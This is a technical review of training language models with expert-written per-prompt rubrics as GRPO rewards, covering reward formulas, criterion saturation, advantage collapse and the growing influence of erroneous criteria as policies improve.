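# Expert-written rubrics as training rewards when models approach or exceed the experts who wrote them

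## What a per-item expert rubric is and how it trains a model

A per-item expert rubric is a list of criteria that a specialist writes for one prompt to a language model. Each criterion is a checkable statement about the answer that adds or subtracts points if it is met. A second model, the grader, marks each criterion as met or not met, and the answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets. Developers use these scores to compare finished models. Since 2025 they have also used them as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model (the policy) produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that received higher rewards.

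*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement, where they turn an examiner's unstated sense of quality into standards that someone else can apply. It distinguishes three types of rubric. Holistic rubrics give one overall mark, analytic rubrics score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. The rubrics that specialists write for single prompts are mostly atomic.

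Rubrics entered training because many useful tasks lack an automatic check. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) relies on such checks. For example, a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, but it can't check advice to a patient this way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) handles such tasks by collecting people's preferences between answers and training a reward model to imitate them, but the resulting scores come without reasons. Grading with a rubric provides reasons and extends automatic grading to open-ended questions. However, it depends strongly on the quality of the grader, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

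It also depends on the specialist, whose knowledge enters only once, when they write the rubric. The policy then trains against that text for hundreds of steps. This makes obvious sense while the specialist's knowledge of the question exceeds the policy's, but is much less obvious once it no longer does. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker supervisors reliably supervise stronger systems. Expert rubrics would qualify if their rewards kept improving a model whose knowledge already exceeded that of the specialists who wrote them.

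### From the specialist to the score

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes how such rubrics are written. Its rubrics serve a benchmark, but a trainer could use the same text as a reward. The team, at the data company Scale AI, recruited 182 professionals in law and finance, who contributed 1,100 tasks modeled on their own work. For each task, the professional who contributed it wrote between 10 and 30 criteria, for a total of 19,356. Each criterion had to test only one thing and contain all the information a grader would need, and most readers had to be able to agree on whether a response met it. Together, the criteria had to cover everything in a perfect response without counting the same mistake twice.

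The author weighted each criterion by first choosing one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole number within that level, on a scale from −10 to +10 without zero. A negative criterion describes something that a good response should not contain, such as a discussion of a section of the tax code irrelevant to the case. A second specialist reviewed and edited the draft. Independent experts then judged whether each criterion was accurate and relevant, and they agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

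Once the rubric is written, a grader model marks each response against it. To test models as graders, Akyürek and colleagues had models and pairs of experts mark the same responses on 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 0.60 with the experts, and the experts reached 0.59 with each other. So a model can mark criteria about as consistently as a professional can. The grader only judges whether a response contains what a criterion describes, so this result doesn't show whether the criterion deserves its points.

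The score, which becomes the rubric reward in training, is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,m_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *k* the number of criteria and *wᵢ* the weight of criterion *i*. The term *mᵢ* is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. Negative weights count in the numerator but not in the denominator. A response that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones therefore scores 1, and a response with enough errors can score below 0.

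Suppose a patient writes: "I pulled a tick off my leg ten days ago, after a hike in Connecticut. A red patch around the bite has been spreading and is now 10 cm across. Otherwise I feel fine. What should I do?" An infectious disease specialist writes six criteria, and a grader applies them to two responses.

| No. | Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States that the rash probably means early Lyme disease | +8 | met | met |
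| 2 | Advises seeing a clinician within a few days | +6 | met | met |
| 3 | Names doxycycline as the treatment | +5 | met | not met |
| 4 | Lists at least two warning signs that need urgent care, such as a drooping face, fainting or a stiff neck | +4 | not met | met |
| 5 | Says that pregnancy or a drug allergy can change the choice of antibiotic | +2 | not met | not met |
| 6 | Tells the patient to wait for a positive blood test before starting treatment | −5 | not met | met |

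The positive weights add up to 25. Response A identifies the disease, sends the patient to a doctor and names the drug, which earns 8 + 6 + 5 = 19 points and a score of 19/25 = 0.76. Response B also identifies the disease and sends the patient to a doctor, and it adds the warning signs. But it loses 5 points for advising the patient to wait for a blood test, because such tests often miss the infection in its first weeks. Its total is 8 + 6 + 4 − 5 = 13 points, for a score of 13/25 = 0.52.

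### From the score to the policy update

A score of 0.76 means little to the training algorithm until there is something to compare it with. Most rubric training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in their *DeepSeekMath* paper of 2024. For each prompt the policy samples a group of *G* responses, and the grader scores them all. The algorithm then converts each reward *Rᵢ* into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

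$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator, as in *OR Else* (2026), to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose the policy produced two more responses to the tick question. Response C meets all five positive criteria and avoids the negative one, so it scores 1.00. Response D only tells the patient to see a clinician this week, so it scores 6/25 = 0.24. The four scores have a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.28, so the advantages are +0.46 for A, −0.39 for B, +1.31 for C and −1.38 for D.

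The update raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, write out the quantity that GRPO maximizes. Response number *i*, with *Tᵢ* tokens (words or pieces of words), contributes the term

$$L_i=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{it}A_i,\ \bar{\rho}_{it}A_i\big)$$

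and GRPO maximizes the average of these terms over the group and over all prompts, minus a penalty *βK*.

The ratio *ρ* is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The version with a bar is the same ratio clipped to the range 1 ± *ε*, with *ε* typically around 0.2. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio much beyond that range in a single update. In the penalty, *K* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has drifted from a fixed reference model, and *β* sets the penalty's weight.

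In this procedure, every token of a response shares the same advantage, as Bansal and colleagues point out. Response B's warning signs were good advice, but the update makes them less likely, along with the bad advice about the blood test. The policy learns which part earned the points only over many groups, in which some responses include the warning signs and others do not.

They also stress that only differences in reward within the group give training a direction. A criterion that every response meets adds the same number of points to each, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and the model learns nothing from a group whose scores are identical.

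The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation favors prompts on which the answers vary little. Suppose that in a later group graded with the tick rubric, three responses score 1.00 and one scores 0.92 because it omits the two-point remark on pregnancy and allergies. The standard deviation is now 0.035, so the slightly incomplete response receives an advantage of −1.73. The algorithm penalizes it more than it penalized Response D, which failed to mention Lyme disease. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, but it gives less weight to hard prompts on which only a few answers succeed.

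### The first training experiments

Training on these rubrics goes back to July 2025, when *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied per-prompt criteria to about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. The experiment mainly used rubrics written by models rather than by human experts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones, each with 7 to 20 criteria, using a reference answer to each question as a stand-in for expert guidance. The model being trained was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It sampled 16 responses per prompt, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and GRPO updated the model for 300 steps.

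The team tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, the grader checked each criterion separately, and a formula added up the weights of the criteria the response met and divided by the sum of all the weights. Negative weights could have pushed scores above 1, so the team rephrased pitfalls as things a response avoids and gave them positive weights. In the implicit version, the grader saw the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, it achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% over a grader that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

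The HealthBench figure warrants some caution because GPT-4o-mini graded responses in both training and testing. The multiple-choice result does not have this weakness, and it is much smaller.

In a side experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. Training with physician-written rubrics gave a score of 34.8%. Model-written rubrics gave 35.9% when the writing model had a reference answer and 32.0% when it did not. Ratings without a rubric gave 23.9%, but letting the grader compare each response with the reference answer raised that to 31.7%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the expert knowledge in the reference, and somewhat less from the checklist form.

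The rubric format helps weak graders. With a 7-billion-parameter model as grader, the medical test score rose from 22.0% with plain ratings to 26.7% with rubrics, nearly what the team got with GPT-4o-mini. A grader does not need to know how to treat Lyme disease if the criterion names the drug. That knowledge comes from the rubric's author, so a grader that only checks the criteria cannot supply what the author did not know.

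Qwen2.5-7B was well below both the physicians and the models that wrote its rubrics, so none of this tested a policy near its supervisors' level.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists later methods that revise the criteria as the policy improves, grade intermediate steps, or extend rubrics to research agents, images and audio. Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, combined expert criteria with an automatic measure of search quality to train a model that rewrites search queries. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports that gains from a fixed rubric leveled off within a few hundred training steps.

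### Answering, recognizing and specifying

Asking whether a model has overtaken a rubric's author conflates several abilities: answering the question, recognizing a strong answer on reading it, and specifying in advance what will make an answer strong. The rubric reward draws directly only on the last of these. It doesn't use the tick specialist's own reply to the patient. That reply might even score badly on the specialist's own rubric, which wouldn't by itself show that the criteria are wrong.

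Motwani and colleagues formally define the difference between a model's ability to produce a good answer and its ability to recognize one, which they call the generation-verification gap. Generative ability is the average quality, *Q*, of a single answer, and verification ability is the average *Q* of the answer the model picks as best from *N* of its own attempts. The gap exists if the second average exceeds the first for some *N*. The team had two versions of Qwen3 write several short stories per prompt and choose the best by pairwise comparison. GPT-5.2, the outside judge, preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time from *N* = 2 onward, and the advantage grew with *N* and with model size.

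This supports the idea that one can recognize better work than one usually produces. It is weaker evidence that a physician can judge a stronger model's advice, because the Qwen models chose among stories they could have written themselves, while the physician has to judge answers he or she might never have thought of.

Specifying what makes an answer good or bad seems to be harder than recognizing it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compared how well models could answer, tell whether an answer had flaws, and state those flaws. The results suggested that models did not state all the flaws they could detect, and there was no sign that larger models were closing this gap. The models also had an advantage over a rubric writer, because they could see the answer they were critiquing.

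People have a similar difficulty. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine programmers set up automatic checks for a model that extracted names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to start grading to find out what their criteria were. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of bad output. Several also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they required only that most of them be. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. The researchers named this criteria drift.

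A study of nine programmers doing a simple task is weak evidence about medical specialists, but *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes among domain experts. It cautions that the outputs may have revealed criteria the experts had missed, or may only have drawn their attention to whatever was on the screen. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) notes that instructors often supplement a published rubric with private criteria for the particular assignment and with expectations they never write down.

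The Vanguard team (Bansal and colleagues) designed its procedure around this difficulty. The team first had experts grade roughly 100 examples and explain their grades, then turned the explanations into criteria. This let experts recognize quality before anyone had to specify it, but it produced one four-part rubric for all prompts rather than a separate one for each.

A model can surpass an author in one of these abilities and stay behind in another. It might give better advice about the tick bite than the specialist would, while the specialist could still pick the better of two such replies. The specialist would then remain a useful judge, even if the six criteria no longer distinguished between the replies. The reverse can also happen. In the HealthBench experiment, models given a reference answer wrote criteria that trained a policy about as well as the physicians' criteria did, but without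 the reference, their criteria did worse than the physicians'.

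## How the training signal fades when every response passes

A rubric loses its training signal one criterion at a time. Once every response in a group meets a criterion, that criterion is saturated and no longer affects which responses GRPO reinforces, even if the expert gave it the largest weight. If every criterion is saturated, all the responses get the same reward, which researchers call advantage collapse.

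### How a saturated criterion drops out

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and all eight responses in a group meet the first nine but only four meet the tenth. Those four score 1.0 and the others score 0.9. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The tenth criterion alone determines the update, even though the first nine supply at least 90% of every score.

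The reason lies in the numerator of the advantage:

$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,(m_{ij}-\bar m_j)$$

Here *W* is the sum of the positive weights, *mᵢⱼ* is 1 if response *i* meets criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, and the *m* with a bar is the share of the group that meets the criterion. For a saturated criterion, both *m* values are 1, so its term is zero whatever its weight. *RuACT* (2026), by researchers at Zhejiang University and Huawei, concludes that trainers can't restore a saturated criterion's training signal by giving it more weight. A larger weight increases *W*, but *W* divides both the reward differences and their standard deviation, so it cancels. A criterion that no response meets also drops out, because both *m* values are 0.

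The division by the standard deviation hides how little of the rubric is still at work. Suppose the four weaker responses had failed five criteria instead of one. The scores would be 1.0 and 0.5, and the advantages would again be +1 and −1. With a single criterion left to separate the responses, the size of the advantages depends only on how many of the eight meet it:

| Responses that meet the last criterion | Advantage of those that meet it | Advantage of those that don't |
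|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

In the last row, all rewards are 1.0, so every advantage is zero. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model remains, and it carries no information about what makes a good answer to this prompt.

The signal from one prompt therefore stays at full strength until all its responses receive the same reward, but the share of prompts that still provide a signal shrinks. Under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, the signal from a single prompt also weakens gradually, and the advantages in the first example would be only +0.05 and −0.05. The third row shows that a saturated criterion can provide a signal again. If the policy later starts to leave out the warning signs of Lyme disease in one response out of eight, that response gets a large negative advantage.

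Having many criteria delays collapse. Suppose each of eight responses has a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently. All eight would pass a single pass/fail check 43% of the time, but they would all meet every criterion in a ten-criterion rubric only about once in 4,600 groups. If the chance per criterion rose to 99%, however, all eight would meet all ten criteria in 45% of groups. Real groups probably collapse sooner, because a model that leaves something out of one response tends to leave it out of the others.

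*ARBOR* (2026) provides some evidence that rubrics help in this way. It trained search agents, and when only the final answer counted, many groups of answers got identical rewards. Adding rubric scores made rewards differ within 32–42% of those groups. The effect was largest where every answer was wrong, since promising searches could still score higher than poor ones. It was weaker in the remaining groups, which include those where every answer was correct.

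Collapse can also occur when no criterion is saturated. If four responses meet only the ninth criterion and the other four only the tenth, all eight have the same total. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) compared the usual weighted average with separate scores for classes of criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, using Qwen3-4B as the policy. The weighted average varied least within groups, with a variance of 0.10, as expected, since an average usually varies less than its parts. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes up for a small spread but not for an exact tie.

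### How often groups collapse

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, counted collapsed groups while training with their method, RACE. A single model, Qwen3-8B, alternated between policy and rubric writer. It received prompts on subjects such as mathematics, code and scientific literature, but no reference answers or outside rubrics. For each prompt it wrote a rubric and sampled eight responses. A much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, then used the rubric to give each response one overall score.

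Chen and colleagues examined 32,653 groups of responses and found that in 24.5% of them, every response received the same reward. In 95.5% of these collapsed groups, every response scored at least 0.8, while in 2.2% every response scored 0.2 or less. They conclude that collapse almost always happens because every response now satisfies the rubric's criteria.

The 95.5% partly reflects how common high scores were, since every response scored at least 0.8 in 75.4% of all groups, collapsed or not. By the study's figures, about 31% of these high-scoring groups collapsed, against 4–5% of the rest, so high scores and collapse clearly go together. But the grader never marked individual criteria, so the study can't show that the criteria were saturated. A small grader that gives every decent-looking answer the same high mark would produce much the same pattern.

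Collapse also did not become more common as the policy trained. The rate was 24.2% around step 50, 28.6% around step 200 and 22.4% around step 700. The average standard deviation within groups fell from 0.073 to 0.064. The rubric writer kept learning during this time, so these figures come from training that already included a remedy for collapse.

Because GRPO divides by the spread of a group's rewards, a smaller spread doesn't in itself weaken the update. But the division magnifies the grader's random errors along with the real differences, and these errors don't shrink as the responses get better. One of the team's ablations fits this explanation. The model trained with RACE, which excludes groups with identical or nearly identical rewards from policy updates, averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks. When the team included all groups, the average fell to 70.8. Exact ties give every response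 an advantage of zero, so near-ties are the more likely cause of the drop.

The team also trained a model on a fixed schedule that alternates 50 steps of policy training with 50 steps of rubric training, following an earlier method called EvoLM. At step 200, 32% of groups had collapsed. The share was 27–29% from step 400 to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. The average benchmark score rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 in the second half of this run.

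The late jump is consistent with a policy outgrowing its rubrics, but it comes from one checkpoint and 100 prompts, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The share of rubrics in a valid format also dropped from 95% to 82% between steps 800 and 1,000, so malformed rubrics, rather than better answers, may explain some of the extra collapse.

### Saturated, alike or equally good

Identical rewards can mean that the rubric has stopped distinguishing different answers, or that the policy has started giving the same answer eight times. Trainers need to know which, because a better rubric won't help in the second case. RACE measures how varied the responses are to tell the two cases apart.

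RACE first picks out groups whose rewards barely differ, either because their standard deviation is very small or because a large share of the response pairs are tied. It then measures how varied the responses are in two ways. The first is the number of distinct three-token sequences as a share of all such sequences in the group, which is low if the responses reuse the same wording. The second is the average distance between vectors that a separate model produces to represent each response's meaning. If both values are low, RACE treats the responses as near-copies and leaves the group out of training. Otherwise, it attributes the similar rewards to the rubric. It still leaves the group out of the policy's update but saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as practice material for the rubric writer.

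The 95.5% figure doesn't reflect this distinction because it comes from sorting collapsed groups by score, so eight near-copies of one good answer count as high-scoring saturation. The text measurements are also limited because they detect differences in wording and content, which may not be differences in quality. Eight physicians might explain the tick bite in eight different ways and all deserve full marks. Identical rewards would then be correct, and the policy would have nothing to learn from comparing the answers.

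Training depends on whether responses that all pass still differ in quality. *RuACT* examined this for each criterion by training Qwen3-4B on the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, with eight responses per prompt, and recorded 122,768 cases of a criterion applied to a group. All eight responses met the criterion in 35.7% of cases and none did in 25.2%, so about 61% of cases had no effect on the update. This share stayed close to 60% at every checkpoint shown, so many criteria were inactive well before the policy had finished improving.

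The researchers then had a separate model rate how well each response fulfilled the criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1, without seeing the pass/fail verdicts. They did this with the model as it was before training. For saturated criteria, the ratings within a group differed in 71% of cases. This can happen with the fourth criterion in the tick rubric, which asks for at least two warning signs. A response that mentions a drooping face and a stiff neck in passing gets the same four points as one that lists five signs and explains where to go with each.

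The 71% probably overstates the loss, because it counts any difference in ratings, however small, and the ratings came from another language model, whose scores the paper does not treat as expert ground truth. Still, the same rater found differences in only 29% of cases for criteria that no response met, so it wasn't just producing noise everywhere.

### Small models and rubrics written by models

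The same process appeared in two other experiments. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with criteria the models wrote for their own reasoning. When the 8-billion-parameter model was not rewarded for writing informative criteria, it gradually learned to satisfy the ones it wrote, and its rubric reward rose. When it was rewarded for writing informative criteria, they became harder to satisfy and its rubric reward fell. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe some criteria becoming saturated while others remained informative, and they replace the saturated ones during training.

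All of this evidence comes from policies with 4 or 8 billion parameters trained on rubrics that models wrote, not from frontier models trained on specialists' criteria. It doesn't show that a policy had caught up with an expert, since all of a model's responses may pass a criterion just because the criterion is easy.

Many of the criteria in the RACE experiment were easy in this sense. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the model trained on the fixed schedule wrote a rubric that required the correct area but also required a response to "identify a maximization method", which almost any competent attempt does. RACE's own rubric for this question also required an explanation of why the best rectangle is a square. Across 100 prompts, only 10% of RACE's criteria specified a concrete expected value early in training, and 18% did at step 700. A rubric in which a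 specialist names the drug, the dose and the exception is harder to satisfy, and policies may take much longer to saturate it.

### A training run on expert-curated criteria

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a small training run that comes closer to the case of interest. The run used 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, a benchmark of complicated instructions, with 81 of them reserved for validation. Each prompt had an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria. The policy, again a small model, was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It trained for 50 steps in groups of eight responses, with Gemini 3 Flash as the grader.

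The mean score on these 81 prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, and the number of perfect responses rose from 21 to 30. Scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. This breakdown is rough because it sorts criteria by keyword and covers only four groups per checkpoint. Even at its best, the policy missed at least one criterion on 51 of the 81 prompts.

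The gain is uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch chose step 25 because it had the highest validation score of the ten checkpoints they monitored, a choice that tends to overstate the gain. When they generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the mean score rose only from 0.772 to 0.795 and the number of perfect responses from 25 to 26.

After step 25 the policy's validation score fell, and by step 45 it was 0.629, well below where it had started. Saturation can't explain the drop, because scores were still far from the rubrics' maximum. The entropy of the policy's outputs, a measure of how varied they are, declined over the same period, so the run may have had the other problem that RACE tries to detect, in which responses become too similar.

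AdvancedIF mostly tests whether a response does what the prompt asks. The run shows that a small model can stop improving with many expert criteria still unmet, but it is weak evidence about models whose knowledge rivals a specialist's.

### Criteria that strong models still fail

Much stronger models also left many expert criteria unmet in a July 2026 study, *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali). Clinicians wrote five difficult scenarios from their own specialties, such as a cardiac arrest during brain surgery and a ruptured aorta at a hospital without vascular surgeons. They drafted an ideal answer to each, from which the team derived 184 criteria weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). Each model answered each scenario once, without tools, and clinicians made the final decision on whether a criterion was met. Claude Opus 4.7 earned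 an average of 47% of the points, GPT 5.4 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%.

The study's main claim is that the models failed the most important criteria most often. The pass rates by weight are as follows:

| Weight | Criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% | 34.1% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
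| 5 | 108 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 41.7% |

The models passed far fewer critical criteria than trivial ones. But they passed criteria of weight 3 and 4 about as rarely as those of weight 5, so failure doesn't increase steadily with importance. The difference comes mostly from the ten trivial criteria. All three models passed every criterion on style and seven of the eight on following instructions. They passed between 28% and 42% of those on reasoning.

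All three models failed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria. In one scenario, a blood marker of heart strain had fallen from 1,240 to 680, which was evidence against ongoing fluid overload. All three models missed this and kept the heart-failure diagnosis from the patient's admission. But 33 of the 55 shared failures came from a single obstetric scenario. In the other four scenarios, all three models failed the same 22 of 70 critical criteria, or 31%.

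The low scores are also partly a result of selection, because Ismail and colleagues kept a scenario only if the three models averaged below 60% on it. The study doesn't measure how often specialists' rubrics leave this much headroom, but it shows that clinicians could still write such rubrics for models from the first half of 2026, at least when they set out to find hard cases.

A broader comparison suggests that benchmarks stay useful longer when experts help curate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated, meaning the top five models' scores were too close to tell apart reliably. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, although age still complicates the comparison. Using open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones made no meaningful difference to saturation.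 These results concern differences between models, whereas GRPO needs differences between responses from the same model, so a benchmark on which five models all score 70% might still separate eight attempts by any one of them.

Akhtar and colleagues also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are equally close together but well below the ceiling. Similarly, in training, a critical criterion that all eight responses fail has no more influence on the update than one they all pass, so a rubric can leave a lot of room for improvement and still give the policy no signal to improve. *RuACT* found both kinds of inactive criterion in 75% of its groups.

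Sampling more responses helped only a little. In cases where the first eight responses had all failed a criterion, 64 further attempts from the untrained model produced at least one that met it 21% of the time. When the researchers took 100 such cases and added the criterion to the prompt, the share of responses that met it rose from 1% to 91%. General instructions to write a better answer raised it only to 3%. So the small model could usually meet the criterion when the prompt stated it, but rarely did otherwise. The rubric reward gave no signal to correct this when every response failed, because GRPO can only reinforce what at least one response in the group already does.

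## Wrong criteria and their growing share of the remaining signal

Some criteria stay unmet because they are wrong. A wrong criterion rewards a false statement or penalizes a true one, so an accurate response can't get full marks. This hardly matters while the policy is weak and loses most of its points on valid criteria. As the policy improves, it loses fewer points on valid criteria but keeps losing points on the wrong ones.

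Suppose 100 criteria carry one point each, 5 of them are wrong, and an accurate response fails all 5. A policy that meets 60% of the 95 valid criteria loses 38 points on them and 5 on the wrong ones, so wrong criteria account for 12% of its 43 lost points. A policy that meets 98% of the valid criteria loses 1.9 points on them and the same 5 on the wrong ones, so wrong criteria account for 72% of its 6.9 lost points.

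In general, if a share *e* of the criteria is wrong and the policy meets a share *p* of the valid ones, the wrong criteria's share of the lost points is

$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-p)}$$

| Share of criteria that are wrong | Policy meets 60% of valid criteria | Policy meets 90% | Policy meets 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 34% |
| 5% | 12% | 34% | 72% |
| 10% | 22% | 53% | 85% |

If 5% of a rubric's criteria are wrong, they account for half of the lost points once the model meets about 95% of the valid ones. At a score of 93%, the model could gain 5 of the remaining 7 points only by becoming less accurate, though a developer might see all 7 as room for improvement.

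### When a wrong criterion changes the policy

A wrong criterion, like any other, affects the GRPO update only if some responses in the group meet it and others don't. If all eight responses are accurate, they all lose the same points. Their scores are too low, but the differences between them don't change, so the policy learns nothing false from the criterion.

A wrong criterion does harm when some responses meet it and others don't. Suppose the specialist who wrote the tick rubric had mistakenly awarded 5 points for telling the patient to wait for a positive blood test, instead of subtracting them. The positive weights now add up to 30. Eight responses meet all five valid criteria, but seven advise starting treatment and one advises waiting. The seven better responses score 25/30 = 0.83 and the worse one scores 1.00. GRPO gives the worse response an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others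 −0.38, so it most strongly reinforces a mistake the policy made in only one of eight attempts.

The effect of wrong criteria on training depends on their share of the variance in reward. If criteria are independent and equally weighted, one that a response meets with probability *q* contributes to the variance in proportion to *q*(1 − *q*). The earlier rubric has 95 valid criteria and 5 wrong ones, each of which rewards a mistake. If the policy makes each mistake in 10% of responses, the wrong criteria supply 2% of the variance when it meets each valid criterion 60% of the time, and 19% when it meets each valid criterion 98% of the time. If it makes each mistake in half of its responses, the shares are 5% and 40%.

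These shares are lower than the 72% of lost points, and they fall to zero if the policy never makes the mistakes. A policy that becomes more accurate in general should also make these mistakes less often, which partly offsets the effect. But GRPO rescales the remaining variation in reward, so the update stays the same size while more of it comes from wrong criteria.

Criteria that the policy still doesn't reliably meet late in training are more likely to be wrong than the rubric's criteria overall. A valid criterion stops contributing to the training signal once the policy reliably meets it, and what the policy learned in pretraining and from other prompts usually helps it do so. A wrong criterion conflicts with that knowledge, so the policy takes longer to meet it consistently. As the policy nears the maximum rubric score, the criteria that still affect training are mostly either hard to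 meet or wrong. This applies much less to the small models used in most rubric experiments, which still leave many valid criteria unmet.

A wrong criterion can also become saturated. If the policy learned to recommend waiting for the blood test in every response, all eight would score 1.00. The criterion would then no longer affect the update, and the scores would not show that the policy had learned a mistake.

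Whether a policy learns a wrong criterion probably depends on the kind of error. The policy could learn a mistyped figure in a single rubric only by memorizing the answer to that prompt, because the figure follows no rule that it could apply elsewhere. But if a specialist requires the same outdated treatment in fifty rubrics, training can teach the policy to recommend that treatment as a general rule.

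### Errors in experts' rubrics

Independent experts who checked the finished PRBench rubrics disagreed with 6.1% of the criteria (Akyürek et al.). Each rubric has about 18 criteria, so this is an average of roughly one disputed criterion per rubric.

The number of wrong criteria could be higher or lower than the number of disputed ones. An expert could mark "disagree" because a criterion was badly constructed or irrelevant, not only because it was inaccurate, and the study doesn't report these reasons separately. An objection can also be mistaken. But an expert who shares the criterion writer's misconception will agree with a wrong criterion.

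Having several experts review each criterion and settle their disagreements can remove some wrong criteria, but PRBench's figure shows that problems can remain even after a second expert has edited the text. Another round of review for PRBench would require 19,356 more judgments from lawyers and finance professionals, plus time to resolve disputes. If review removed four of the five wrong criteria in the opening example, the last one would still account for about a third of the points lost by the policy that meets 98% of the valid criteria. Adjudication also works poorly for mistakes common to a whole profession, and if one specialist is right and two colleagues are wrong, a majority vote makes the rubric worse.

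More concrete examples come from finance. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *FinAutoRubric*, present a system in which models write rubrics for financial research. To evaluate it, three analysts compared its rubrics with expert-written ones on 45 questions from three public benchmarks. Three of the 45 expert rubrics contained a factual error:

- A rubric about the restaurant chain Shake Shack let changes in administrative and pre-opening costs affect restaurant-level profit, a measure that excludes both.
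- A rubric about Intel stated that revenue in two divisions fell in 2024, when it rose in both.
- A rubric about Tesla gave the wrong figure for car sales in the fourth quarter of 2024.

The Tesla rubric required automotive sales of $18.83 billion and total automotive revenue of $19.7 billion, but its figures for sales, regulatory credits and leasing add up to $19.97 billion. One analyst recognized the sales figure as the previous quarter's. The generated rubric gives sales of $18.66 billion, from Tesla's statement of operations. A strict grader would deny a point to a response with this figure and award it to one that copied the wrong quarter's. A lenient grader might accept both figures, since they differ by less than 1%.

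An error in 3 of 45 rubrics, or 7%, implies a much lower rate per criterion, because each rubric has many criteria. But the count is incomplete, because it omits a contradiction that Lee and colleagues describe in another of the 45, the expert rubric for QVC, a shopping company. The task is to calculate QVC's debt as a multiple of its annual earnings, before and after subtracting its cash. The rubric correctly lists earnings of $888 million, then requires the response to divide by $880 million, then requires the ratios that only $888 million produces. No consistent calculation can meet all these criteria. A response that uses $888 million throughout loses 4 of the 36 points, so it can score at most 0.89.

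In training, the QVC error would probably do little damage. If every response divides by $888 million, the two faulty criteria affect none of the comparisons. A response that divides by $880 million gains those 4 points but loses 10 on the final ratios, so the accurate responses still score higher. In the Tesla rubric, no other criterion depends on the quarterly sales figure, so nothing offsets the error. An error's effect therefore depends on the other criteria as well as on its own weight. Lee and colleagues did not train a model on any of these rubrics, so these predictions are untested.

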